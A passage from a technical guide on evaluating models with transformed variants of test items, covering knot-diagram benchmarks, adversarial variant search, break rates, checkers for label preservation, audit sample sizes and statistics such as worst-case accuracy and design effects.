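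| Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 50.0 | 55.5 |

Random guessing on 200 pairs would usually score between 43 and 57 per cent, so only two of these eight scores are clearly better than chance. Both models have since been superseded, so the scores don't measure what current models can do.

Claude did far better when the variants were close together. In another task, it saw two drawings of the same knot with the same number of crossings and had to decide whether the underlying diagrams were identical, apart from labelling. Given images, it was right 90.5 per cent of the time. The two tasks require ruling out different wrong answers, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with Claude being able to match a diagram redrawn in another style but not follow the knot through a series of moves.

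The same-knot scores may be slightly too low. The task appears to count a knot and its mirror image as the same knot, but the prompt does not mention this. A model that correctly distinguished a left-handed trefoil from a right-handed one would lose marks for it.

### Diagrams that random walks tend to miss

Reidemeister moves can turn any diagram of a knot into any other, but a random walk may be very unlikely to reach some diagrams. The clearest examples are the *hard* diagrams of the unknot, a loop that can be drawn with no crossings. A diagram of the unknot is hard if Reidemeister moves cannot untangle it without first adding crossings.

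A ten-crossing diagram called the Culprit is a small example. *Unknotting Unknots* (2010) untangles it in ten moves by first pushing one strand over another, which takes it to 12 crossings. Burton, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Hard Diagrams of the Unknot*, found a way that needs only one extra crossing if the diagram lies on a sphere, where a strand can swing around the back. They measure hardness by

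m(D) = Top(D) − cr(D),

where cr(D) is the number of crossings in the diagram and Top(D) is the highest number that the best untangling sequence has to reach. By searching every possible sequence, they proved that one 28-crossing diagram has m(D) = 3. Such searches quickly become impractical. For several older examples, the search outgrew about 8 gigabytes of memory, and they could show only that m(D) was at least 2. *Hard diagrams of split links* (2024) reports that three extra crossings was still the most that anyone had verified for an unknot.

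Deliberately complicating a diagram does not work well either. Applebaum, Blackwell and colleagues (2024), in *The unknotting number, hard unknot diagrams, and reinforcement learning*, trained one program to complicate unknots with Reidemeister moves while another tried to untangle them, but they had little success in producing hard diagrams. They later found about 2.5 million hard diagrams as a by-product of other work, in which they switched the upper and lower strands at chosen crossings of complicated knots until the knots became unknots. Most of these diagrams had fewer than 35 crossings. Hard diagrams are therefore plentiful at sizes close to those in KnotBench, but it helps to start from outside the equivalence class when looking for them.

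A test can be too easy if it leaves out unknots like the Culprit. A model that only cancelled kinks and overlaps could recognise many of the unknots that a random walk produces, but it would get stuck on the Culprit. Jaretzki's shuffling program partly prevents this by making many random moves and then removing all the kinks and overlaps that can be undone immediately.

How hard a diagram is to untangle depends on the method, though. In *Hard unknots are often easy from a different perspective*, Cantarella, Schumacher and Shonkwiler (2026) present a program called ReAPR that reroutes whole strands at once. When it gets stuck, it builds the knot as a curve in three dimensions and draws a new diagram from another angle. They used it to untangle about 2.6 million diagrams, including every published hard unknot they knew of, in under 30 seconds of computing time. Regina's simplifier, which relies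 on Reidemeister moves, solved almost none of the largest collection. A tester should therefore choose variants that are hard for the particular shortcut they suspect. Rerouting whole strands and changing the viewpoint could also help generate variants, since one such step can change a diagram as much as many small moves.

### Small classes and uniform samples

None of this is necessary when the equivalence class is small, because the tester can try every variant. A graph with five vertices, for example, has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 relabellings. Testing them all gives the exact average accuracy for the class and reveals every relabelling on which the model fails.

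A graph with 20 vertices has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings, but a standard shuffling program can still pick one uniformly at random. The average over a few hundred such picks estimates the average over the class, and unlike an estimate from a random walk, it doesn't depend on a starting point or run length. But the worst case in the sample may not be the worst in the class. If a model fails on one relabelling in a million, a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss the failure.

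### Searching for the variants that do most harm

Testers can deliberately look for rare failures when these matter. *LPDS* (logic-preserving difficulty scaling; Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searches through versions of a word problem for ones that a particular model is likely to get wrong. The main experiment uses 100 templates from GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into forms with blanks for names and numbers. One template asks how long it takes someone to peel and sauté a given number of shrimps or onions. If the cook peels 6 a minute and sautés them in batches of 30 that take 10 minutes each, then 90 shrimps take 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. A program can recompute the answer for any allowed numbers.

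The search needs a way to tell which versions are harder. Mondorf and colleagues first collect 200 correct responses by the model to versions of the same template and average the model's internal activity over each response. They then measure how far the activity for a new response lies from this group, taking into account how much the correct responses differ among themselves. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, a wrong answer had a higher difficulty score than a right one 80 per cent of the time on GSM-Symbolic. The search then repeats the following steps 15 times for each template:

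1. Change one blank at a time in the versions found so far, and add some versions picked at random from the whole template.
2. Rank these candidates with a cheap score that does not require the model to answer them.
3. Choose 16 candidates for a full test, about 60 per cent from the top of the ranking and the rest at random.
4. Run the model on them, compute the full difficulty score, and keep the 16 hardest versions found so far.

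After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's median accuracy on the retained versions had fallen to zero, meaning that for at least half of the templates, the model got every retained version wrong.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared the search with sampling the same number of versions at random. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell by 17.6 per cent under the search and 9.7 per cent under random sampling, relative to the original GSM8K problems. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell by 9.0 and 2.2 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B was the most robust, dropping 2.3 per cent under the search. All the models were older ones with freely available weights, which the search requires because it uses the models' internal activity. A simpler score that compares only the wording of the responses worked almost as well, and would also work for models that testers can use only through an interface.

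These drops are averages over all the versions that the search tested, including the ones it picked at random, so they are not worst cases. They also don't estimate ordinary performance, because the search targets failures. The random sample is more useful to someone whose problems have typical names and numbers, while the search is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a model can fail badly on a problem it seems able to solve.

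Searching for failures also tends to collect faulty variants. If one variant in a hundred has the wrong recorded answer, a model that solves it correctly will appear to fail, and the search may keep returning to similar variants. The tester should inspect the variants that the search finds, even if a random sample from the template seemed free of errors.

### Rewriting with a language model

Filling in a template changes only its blanks, but Singh and colleagues use language models to change the whole story of a problem while keeping its numbers and answer. A question about the spread of a plague might become one about a rumour or a fire. They either give a model the worked answer and ask for a question that fits it, or give it the question and ask for new facts with the same numbers.

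A program then compares the numbers, and another language model judges whether the answer still looks right. The next step removes any variant whose word-count similarity to the original or to another variant is above 0.85, on a scale where 1 means the words occur in the same proportions. Human reviewers examine the rest. Singh and colleagues started with 100 GSM8K problems and 1,000 rewrites, and kept 685 variants.

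The next step is an optional "strictness" filter. Three models that are not in the final test answer every variant, and the filter removes some or all of those that all three get right. The table shows how much the choice of filter affects the results for the 14 models tested.

| Filter | Variants kept | Average accuracy drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 2.29 |
| Medium | 300 | 4.02 |
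| Maximum | 111 | 12.00 |

The 12-point drop overstates the effect of a new story because the maximum filter keeps only variants that at least one of the three models got wrong. The same filter would make the original problems look harder too. The unfiltered drop of 2.29 points is closer to the effect of the rewriting, and is about twice the drop for paraphrases. But it is an average over stories written by a few language models, and some of those stories added work to the problem. One rewrite replaced $11 in change with 1 per cent of $1,100, which is the same amount but takes an extra step to calculate.

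### How many variants, and how to split them

The right number of variants depends on what the tester wants to estimate. For an average, adding source items is usually better than making more variants of the old ones, because a model's results on variants of the same item tend to be correlated. KnotBench has up to 512 images per knot, but it includes only 1,951 of the 352,152,252 knots in Regina's tables for the same range of crossings. When some items have more variants than others, Singh and colleagues average within each item first, so that every item counts equally.

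Worst-case accuracy depends on the number of variants, so evaluators must fix that number in advance and report it with the score. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of being right on each variant, independently of the others. Its chance of being right on every variant is about 60 per cent with 10 variants, but less than 1 per cent with 100. Worst-case scores for two models are therefore comparable only if both models were tested on the same number of variants, chosen in the same way.

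The tester should also record the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. KnotBench computes the seed for each walk from the knot, its handedness and the walk's number, so anyone can regenerate the same diagrams. The image files match only if the drawing software and fonts are the same versions. Once a test set has been public for a while, a new seed can provide variants that no model could have seen in training.

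Duplicates waste effort and give some variants extra weight. A walk can return to a diagram it has already visited, and different relabellings of a symmetrical graph can produce the same graph. Regina's signature works well for finding repeated knot diagrams because it ignores labels and orientation on the page. It also ignores reflection, so a tester who cares about handedness must compare mirror images separately.

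All the variants of one source item should be in the same split. Jaretzki used 20 per cent of his shuffled diagrams for validation and does not say that he kept each knot's 89 diagrams together. If he assigned them at random, almost every validation knot also appeared in training, and the network could score well by identifying the knot and outputting its memorised label. He also trained on knots with up to 11 crossings in their simplest form and tested on those with 12, which avoids the problem. For a version of the network that also received some known properties of each knot, the average error in volume was 0.55 on the first split and 0.85 on the second. Some of that increase may be because the 12-crossing knots are more complex.

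Liu and Liu put each knot entirely in one split, together with any other knots that share several standard mathematical measurements with it. Mondorf and colleagues likewise keep each template in one split when they train models on their variants. In *RL unknotter, hard unknots and unknotting number* by Dranowski, Kabkov and Tubbenhauer (2026), a trained program untangles a collection of especially hard unknots in about 95 per cent of runs. The program was trained on the same collection, so Dranowski and colleagues describe the result as a measure of repeated search on familiar inputs.

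## Checking that the property survived

A transformation that looks safe may still change the target property in some variants. A correct answer to one of those variants then doesn't match the recorded label, so the tester marks it wrong. This is the method's main pitfall, because the resulting drop in accuracy looks just like a real failure to generalise.

*Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), which presents a way of training image classifiers, leaves out rotation for photographs of house numbers because it can turn a 6 into a 9. It also leaves out sideways shifts, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the picture can look like a 3. Augmentation can damage the meaning of text just as easily. Cho and colleagues describe a program that misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020)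 gives an example in which a program that replaces words with supposed synonyms changed "riveting" to "baffling" in a favourable film review, while the recorded label remained "positive".

The *break rate* is the share of variants in which the transformation changed the target property. It makes sense to include variants like the "apitpul" question, whose text no longer determines an answer. Researchers who transform training data often report the chance that the label survives, which *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) calls the *safety* of a transformation. A safety of 95 per cent is a break rate of 5 per cent.

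### How broken variants lower a score

Suppose a model's accuracy is a, both on source items and on intact variants, so the transformation does it no harm. Write v for the break rate and b for the chance that the model's answer to a broken variant matches the old label. Its accuracy on all the variants is then

(1 − v)a + vb,

and the apparent accuracy drop is

a − [(1 − v)a + vb] = v(a − b).

With a = 0.92, v = 0.05 and b = 0.02, the drop is 0.05 × (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points, and the entire drop is spurious.

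b depends on the task. If the answers are numbers, a model that correctly solves the altered problem will almost never give the old answer, so b is close to zero. If there are only two labels, every mistake on a broken variant matches the old label. A model that is right about 92 per cent of all texts, broken or not, then has b = 0.08 and appears to lose 4.2 points. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time has b = 0.40 and appears to lose only 1 point. Broken variants therefore lower the scores of good models most, and can make a weak model look more robust than a strong one.

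Broken variants lower worst-case accuracy even more. If one variant in 20 is broken and each source item has ten variants, a perfect model would score only about 60 per cent.

A tester who has estimated v and b can use the measured accuracy on all variants, A, to calculate the accuracy on intact ones as (A − vb)/(1 − v). If the model above had scored 0.80 on the variants, its accuracy on the intact ones would be about 0.84, so about 8 of the 12 points lost would reflect a real drop in accuracy.

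If all the variants can be checked, it is better to remove the broken ones and score the rest. *FaithformBench* (2026) did this in a test with the opposite aim, where each edit was meant to make a step of mathematical reasoning invalid. A panel of three language models judged that 2.2 per cent of the 12,784 edits had failed to do so. Excluding them changed no model's main score on any dataset by more than 0.01.

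### False alarms in half a million tests

Cho and colleagues measured how often metamorphic tests of language models raise false alarms. They implemented 36 metamorphic relations from their catalogue and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. For each task, they drew 1,000 source items from a standard dataset. They used ordinary code for simple changes, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant sentence, and the language model Hermes 2 for complex ones, such as paraphrases.

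Each test group consisted of a source item and one or more variants made from it. Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 groups across GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The violation rate was 18 per cent overall, with 14 per cent for GPT-4, 18 per cent for Llama and 21 per cent for Hermes 2. It varied much more between relations than between models, ranging from 0 to 80 per cent.

Three of the researchers then read 967 of the violations, about three for each combination of model, task and relation, and judged 62 per cent to be real faults. (The paper's figures do not quite agree with one another. Its introduction says 937 violations, and its tables add up to 549,548 groups.)

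Faulty transformations were the most common cause of the false alarms. Some changed the text too much, as in "apitpul", and others changed it too little in tests where the transformation was supposed to change the answer.

Most of the remaining false alarms came from comparing the answers. When answers were free text, a small language model scored their similarity, and a score above 0.8 counted as agreement. In question answering, 31 per cent of the false alarms arose because this method did not match "unknown" with equivalent phrasings. In the relation-naming task, 24 per cent arose because several answers were correct. For instance, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

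Only faulty transformations count towards the break rate. The 38 per cent of violations that were false alarms also include comparison errors, which would have occurred even with perfect variants, so that figure is not a break rate. It is also not the false-alarm rate for all violations, because the researchers read equal numbers of common and rare kinds. In *LLMORPH*, a later paper about the software, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) say that the false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on the relation and task.

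Repeating a test does not remove broken variants. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 violating groups nine times each. Among the false alarms caused by faulty transformations, 46 per cent failed all ten times, compared with 21 per cent of the real faults. A broken variant has the wrong label on every run, while randomness in the model's answers may make a real fault appear only on some runs.

The datasets included correct answers for the source items, so Cho and colleagues could also compare the metamorphic tests with ordinary marking. The table gives shares of all test groups, which add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because of rounding.

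| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

In 27 per cent of groups, the model was wrong about the source item but answered consistently, so the metamorphic test missed the error. The source answer was wrong in roughly 37 per cent of all groups, and the relations flagged only about 10 per cent of all groups as having this error.

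Cho and colleagues present the 11 per cent as faults that ordinary marking misses, since the model answered the source item correctly and then gave an incompatible answer to a variant. But a good model will also do this when the variant has not preserved the property. Some of the 11 per cent must therefore be false alarms, and the labels on the source items cannot be used to identify them.

### What people saw in altered texts

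Researchers had run into the same problem a few years earlier with text attacks, which are programs that search for small edits to a text that change a classifier's answer. Many of them swap words for synonyms, on the assumption that this preserves the meaning.

Morris and colleagues asked people to read the output of two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, and rate how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues considered an average of 4 good enough, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker also found new errors in 38 per cent of the altered texts.

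Morris and colleagues then made a stricter version of TextFooler, which required swapped words and whole sentences to be much more similar to the originals and rejected any new grammatical error. Readers now rated its output about 4 on average. Its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets, including from 86.6 to 10.6 per cent on single-sentence film reviews. The original success rates clearly exaggerated how fragile the classifiers were, although some of the lost attacks may still have been valid, because strict limits also rule out many harmless swaps.

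The lax checking had also distorted the comparison between attacks. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because TextFooler accepted worse variants. When both search methods were held to the same limits, GeneticAttack's did slightly better.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the *Adversarial GLUE* benchmark by applying 14 attack methods to five standard language tasks. Five people labelled each automatically generated example that reached the final stage, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label. They reported that around 90 per cent of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

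That figure is misleading, because most of the examples never reached a human reader. One automatic filter discarded examples that failed to fool two further models, a test unrelated to meaning. Another discarded word-level examples with more than 15 per cent of the words changed. These filters removed 77 to 85 per cent of the examples from the five word-level attacks, depending on the task. By the paper's filtering figures, annotators rejected 53 to 71 per cent of the examples they read. For 18 to 31 per cent, at least four annotators agreed on a different label, and the other rejected examples failed because the annotators disagreed.

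Even these rates are probably too high, because individual annotators were right on only 80 to 89 per cent of unaltered examples. If five annotators are each right 85 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, they will reject about one unaltered example in six under the same rule.

In the first part of their survey for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label five altered reviews each and, for comparison, five unaltered ones. The reviews came in random order, and nobody saw two versions of the same text. People's labels matched the recorded ones for 88.8 per cent of the unaltered reviews but only 71.9 per cent of the altered ones. Agreement for individual attacks ranged from 55 per cent, which is close to guessing, to 88 per cent.

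The formula for the apparent drop also applies to people. Their accuracy fell by 16.9 points, so v(a − b) = 0.169, with a = 0.888. If every broken review had clearly switched to the opposite sentiment, b would be 0.112 and the break rate about 22 per cent. If the broken reviews had instead become so unclear that people guessed, b would be 0.5 and the break rate about 44 per cent.

These attacks, like any search for failures, tend to collect variants in which the property did not survive. Several later benchmarks instead audit random samples of variants and report the results for each kind of change.

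*Brittlebench* (2026) had three experts read 35 variants for every combination of benchmark and transformation, and a language model judge 100 for each. The model found only five failures among 2,400. The results were worse for *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), which checked 50 paraphrases from each of three language models and found that 96, 78 and 62 per cent preserved the meaning. At least 94 per cent of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so checking only for awkward wording would have missed most of those that changed the meaning.

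### Choosing a checker

A checker is a procedure, independent of the model under test, that confirms a variant still has the target property. The checkers below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, though the order can change with the task.

**Exact invariants.** An invariant is a quantity that is the same for all items with the same target property. If it differs between a source item and its variant, the variant is certainly broken. Suppose a bug in a drawing program swaps the strands at one crossing of a three-crossing trefoil. The result is an unknot, and the Alexander polynomial, a standard knot invariant, changes from t² − t + 1 to 1. But most invariants can also be the same for items with different target properties. The Alexander polynomial is the same for left-handed and right-handed trefoils, and it equals 1 for some knotted loops as well as for the unknot. Checking several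 invariants makes it less likely that a broken variant goes undetected.

A solver works out the variant's answer from scratch. After a graph is relabelled, for example, a search program can check whether a path still connects the two vertices named in the question. This checks the property directly, but only for the formal version of the problem. If someone rewrites a word problem so that a shopkeeper buys apples instead of selling them, a solver that uses the old formula will wrongly confirm the old answer. Hard problems may also take too long to solve.

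**Program tests.** For code, the tester can run the original program and its variant on the same inputs and compare the results. Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) used tests in *SCRBench* to check variants of 418 short Python programs. A variant meant to preserve behaviour had to pass every test, and one meant to alter it had to fail at least one. They added a test to eight of the programs because the existing tests did not cover some unusual inputs. A failed test can prove that a variant is broken, but a broken variant can still pass every test if the change is in code that no test runs.

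**Inverse transformation.** If a change is reversible, the tester can undo it and compare the result with the source item. This works well for ciphers, renamed variables and rewritten molecular notation, where the main danger is losing information. A match does not show that the property survived. Turning a 6 upside down and back recovers the original image, but the upside-down image shows a 9. The check can also miss a mistake that the program makes in both directions, because the two errors can cancel out.

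In **blind human relabelling**, people label a mixture of source items and variants without knowing which is which, as in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey. Their accuracy on the source items shows how many mistakes to expect even when nothing has been changed. It is safest to ask people for the label itself. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. Asking whether the meaning is the same can also miss a changed label. For example, changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning, but it could change the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

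A second language model can check thousands of variants cheaply, but reliability depends on the model. Saghatchian and colleagues asked five models whether pairs of programs were equivalent, and their accuracy ranged from 55.5 to 99.7 per cent. The weakest, GPT-4.1-nano, recognised only 11.6 per cent of the equivalent pairs, so as a checker it would have rejected almost nine in ten good variants. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79 per cent after one change to 61 per cent after five, so this check may be less reliable for variants made with long sequences of transformations.

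The tester should therefore test the judge first. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does this with two kinds of rewrite, one that reverses the correct verdict and one that changes only the wording. A good judge should change its verdict for the first and keep it for the second. Comparing a sample of the judge's verdicts with people's is also useful. In *FaithformBench*, people and the panel of models disagreed about 9 of 219 items, and in 7 of those the models had rejected an edit that a person accepted. The judge should not be the model under test or a closely related one, because it may misread a variant in the same way.

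None of these methods can rule out that an intact variant is simply harder than its source item, which needs separate controls.

### How many variants to audit

If a checker is too slow or expensive to run on every variant, the tester can audit a random sample. When the true break rate is v, the chance of finding no broken variants in a sample of n is

(1 − v)ⁿ.

If the break rate v is 0.01, the chance of finding no breaks in n = 300 variants is about 0.049. Finding none therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the break rate is below about 1 per cent. When an audit finds no breaks, the 95 per cent upper limit on the break rate is about 3/n. If it finds three breaks in 300 variants, the best estimate is 1 per cent, but the upper limit is about 2.6 per cent.

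A small audit can miss many broken variants. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, had a language model judge about 50 variants of each kind. The judge found no broken ones among rewritten descriptions of tool settings, which the paper describes as the riskiest kind. Even if every verdict was right, the break rate for that kind could be as high as 6 per cent, enough to lower the score of the model in the first example by more than 5 points.

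The same applies to the 16 code transformations that passed Hort and colleagues' manual check. Finding no faults in 20 outputs from one transformation shows only that its break rate is below about 14 per cent, and Hort and colleagues acknowledge that more extensive checks might find further faults.

Each transformation needs its own audit, because a pooled sample can hide one bad transformation among several good ones. Each audit should also sample from many source items, because variants of the same item tend to lose the property together.

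It also helps to audit the model's failures and passes separately. Here is what the first example would look like with 10,000 variants.

| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intact variants | 8,740 | 760 |
| Broken variants | 10 | 490 |

Only 5 per cent of the variants are broken, but they make up 39 per cent of the failures. For a model that is right 99 per cent of the time on intact variants, they would make up 84 per cent. The better the model, the more likely a failure is due to a broken variant. Reading the failures is therefore the quickest way to find out whether a drop in accuracy is real.

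Auditing only the failures would bias the result, because removing broken variants from the failures can only raise the model's score. The passes may also include broken variants, since a model that overlooks a real change to the target property will repeat the old answer and be marked correct. Auditing the passes shows how often this happens.

The two audits together give an estimate of the overall break rate. Suppose the tester checks 150 failures and 150 passes from the table, and finds 59 broken variants among the failures and none among the passes. Failures make up 12.5 per cent of all variants, so the estimated break rate is 0.125 × 59/150, or about 4.9 per cent. The break rate among passes could still be as high as 2 per cent, which would add at most 1.75 percentage points to the overall rate. Auditors should see the two groups mixed together, without the model's answers, so that they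 do not look harder for flaws in a variant when the model got it wrong.

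## Scoring the answers and knowing how sure to be

After removing the broken variants, the tester has a table of answers with one row for each source item. Three summaries of such a table are common, and they can give very different impressions of the same model:

- *Accuracy drop* is accuracy on the source items minus accuracy on their variants.
- *Consistency* is how often the model gives the same answer to two variants of one source item, whether or not the answer is right.
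- *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of source items on which the model is right for every variant tried.

The table below uses invented data to show a model's answers to five word problems. The variants change only the names and the setting, so the correct answer is the same across each row.

| Problem | Correct answer | Source item | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
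| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| D | 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| E | 18 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The model is right on three of the five source items and 12 of the 20 variants. Both figures are 60 per cent, so the accuracy drop is zero. Each problem has six pairs of variants, and the answers match in 20 of the 30 pairs, so consistency is 67 per cent. The model gets all four variants right only on problem A, so worst-case accuracy is 20 per cent.

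The drop is zero because the model does worse on the variants of B and C but better on those of D, and the changes cancel. E gets a perfect consistency score because the model gets it wrong in the same way every time. B and E get the same worst-case accuracy, although the model makes only one mistake on B. Someone who cares about average performance on unfamiliar inputs needs the accuracy drop, while worst-case accuracy is more useful where a single failure would be serious.

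Some testers compare each variant with its source item instead of with the other variants. In the table, 14 of the 20 variants match their source, so consistency by this measure is 70 per cent. Testers should report which pairs they compare. If a transformation changes the correct answer from y to g(y), the tester applies g to the model's answer to the source item before comparing it with the answer to the variant. This is usually impossible when a word problem gets new numbers, because nobody can work out the new answer from the old one alone, but the two accuracy measures still work for such problems.

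### Worst-case accuracy depends on the number of variants

If the model has probability pᵢ of being right on a randomly chosen variant of item i, and k variants of each item are chosen independently, the expected worst-case accuracy is the average of pᵢᵏ over the items. This average never rises as k increases, and it approaches the share of items on which the model never fails.

A tester who has tried m variants of each item can work out what a smaller test would have shown. If the model was right on c of them, the chance that k variants picked from the m are all correct is

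(c choose k) / (m choose k).

Averaging this over the five problems in the table gives a worst-case accuracy of 60 per cent for one variant, 43 for two, 30 for three and 20 for all four, all from the same set of model answers. Researchers can use the formula to compare a new study that has ten variants per item with an older one that used four.

*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used programs to generate versions of 501 mathematics questions with pictures, and tested models on ten versions of each. GPT-4o was right on 63.7 per cent of all the versions, but it got all ten right for only 34.7 per cent of the questions. The second figure would have been about 1 per cent if the model's chance of success had been the same on every question, and 63.7 per cent if it had always got either all or none of a question's versions right. The actual result lies between these, so the failures were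 concentrated in some questions, but they included questions that the model sometimes got right.

Worst-case accuracy sometimes levels off quickly as more transformations are tried. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) tested image classifiers on 775 combinations of small rotations and shifts for each image. A finer grid of 7,500 lowered accuracy only slightly further. Nearby angles usually produce the same answer, so a grid can cover a small range of rotations well, but no such grid exists for the infinitely many diagrams of a knot.

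### Proving errors without an answer key

As in metamorphic testing, two different answers to variants with the same correct answer show that at least one is wrong. Counting such disagreements also gives a lower limit on the model's error rate. Write d for the disagreement rate, which is the share of pairs with different answers, and e₁ and e₂ for the error rates on the two members of the pairs. Every disagreement involves at least one error, so

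d ≤ e₁ + e₂,

and the mean error rate, (e₁ + e₂)/2, is at least d/2. A model that changes its answer on 30 per cent of pairs must be wrong at least 15 per cent of the time.

The same inequality applies to two classifiers that label the same input. AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) uses it to show that the classifiers' disagreement rate can be anywhere from zero to twice the test error. In practice, two networks trained on the same data disagreed at a rate close to the test error. This empirical finding concerns separately trained networks, so it doesn't establish that one model's disagreement across variants estimates its error rate.

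For tasks with only two labels, a tighter bound is available. Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, derived it for pairs of independently trained classifiers, but the algebra also works for variants if the tester draws both variants of each item independently at random. If the model is wrong on a share eₓ of the variants of item x, its two answers differ with probability 2eₓ(1 − eₓ). Averaging over the items gives d ≤ 2e(1 − e), where e is the overall error rate, and therefore

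e ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

With d = 0.30, the error rate must be at least 18.4 per cent rather than 15.

Broken variants weaken these bounds because the model may be right to change its answer. If each pair consists of a source item and one variant, and the break rate is v, broken variants can explain at most a share v of the disagreements. The mean error rate is then at least

(d − v) / 2.

With d = 0.30 and v = 0.04, the bound falls from 15 to 13 per cent. If both members of a pair are variants, either could be broken, so the tester must subtract 2v instead of v. The safest bound uses the upper confidence limit on the break rate from the audit and the lower limit on d.

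With k variants per item, the tester counts how often the model gave its most common answer. At most one answer is correct, so the model cannot have been right more often than that. If the most common answer appears M times, then at least k − M answers are wrong, and the overall error rate is at least

1 − (average of M/k over the items).

In the table, M is 4, 3, 2, 3 and 4, which gives a minimum error rate of 20 per cent. The pairwise bound gives only 17 per cent. The true error rate on the variants is 40 per cent, and most of the difference comes from problem E, where the model repeats a wrong answer. For k = 2, the formula reduces to d/2. If some variants may be broken, the tester subtracts v from the result.

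None of these bounds holds when a question has several correct answers. Two plans for stacking the same blocks can both work, so the tester would have to compare something with a single correct value, such as the length of the shortest plan. The bounds can also fail for free text, where mismatched phrasings caused some of the false alarms in Cho and colleagues' tests. High consistency does not limit how high the error rate can be, which matters when people use consistency checks on systems whose answers nobody can grade.

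### Why 5,000 answers can be worth only 243

A model's results on variants of one item are correlated, so the fiftieth variant of a problem provides much less information than the first variant of a new one. Treating every variant as a separate question therefore understates the uncertainty in the score.

Write r for the correlation between the model's scores on two variants of the same item. If r is 0, the variants behave like unrelated questions. If r is 1, the model gets either all or none of an item's variants right. Let σ² be the variance of a single score. The sum of m scores for one item has variance

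mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²,

where the second term comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of variants. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the item's average score:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the *design effect*. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated questions that would give an equally precise average.

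Take 100 source items with 50 variants each and r = 0.4. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.4 = 20.6, so the 5,000 answers carry as much information as about 243 unrelated ones. At 85 per cent accuracy, the standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 243) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. Treating all 5,000 answers as independent would give 0.5 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore about 4.5 points either side of the score, instead of 1 point.

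More variants per item would hardly help. With 100 variants per item, the effective sample size would rise only from 243 to 246, and no number of variants could raise it above 100/0.4 = 250. Spreading the original 5,000 answers over 500 items with ten variants each would raise the effective sample size to about 1,087 and cut the standard error to 1.1 points.

Effects of this size occur in real tests. Miller (2024) analysed Anthropic models' scores on MGSM, a set of 250 school arithmetic problems in ten languages, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The standard error was 0.86 points when he treated the 2,500 questions as independent, but 1.62 when he allowed for correlation between translations of the same problem. The ratio of 1.88 implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a within-item correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, allowing for the shared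 passages tripled the standard error.

Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, made 35,368 variants of 100 university mathematics problems, such as integrals and limits. When they treated the variants as independent, the 95 per cent intervals were about half a point either side. They thought this was unrealistically narrow, but that counting only the 100 original problems would be too cautious. They therefore used the other models' results to estimate how hard each variant was, subtracted the score they would expect from a model of that strength from its actual score, and added up the differences for each original problem. This widened the intervals to about 2.4 points either side, which is what roughly 1,440 independent questions would give.

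That adjustment removes much of the variation in difficulty between the original problems, which makes sense for comparing models on this particular set. But an interval for how well a model solves integrals in general must also account for the chance that another 100 problems would have been easier or harder, so it would probably be wider.

### Analyses that keep an item's variants together

The simplest sound analysis of an accuracy drop calculates one number per source item. For each item i, the tester subtracts the average score on the variants from the score on the source item to get Dᵢ. The average of these differences is the accuracy drop, provided that every item has the same number of variants, and its standard error is

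s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of source items. Each item contributes only one difference, so the correlation between its variants no longer causes a problem.

In the table, the differences are 0, 0.25, 0.5, −0.75 and 0. Their average is zero, but the standard error is 21 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval suited to such a small sample runs from −58 to +58 points, so the zero average is almost no evidence that the transformation is harmless.

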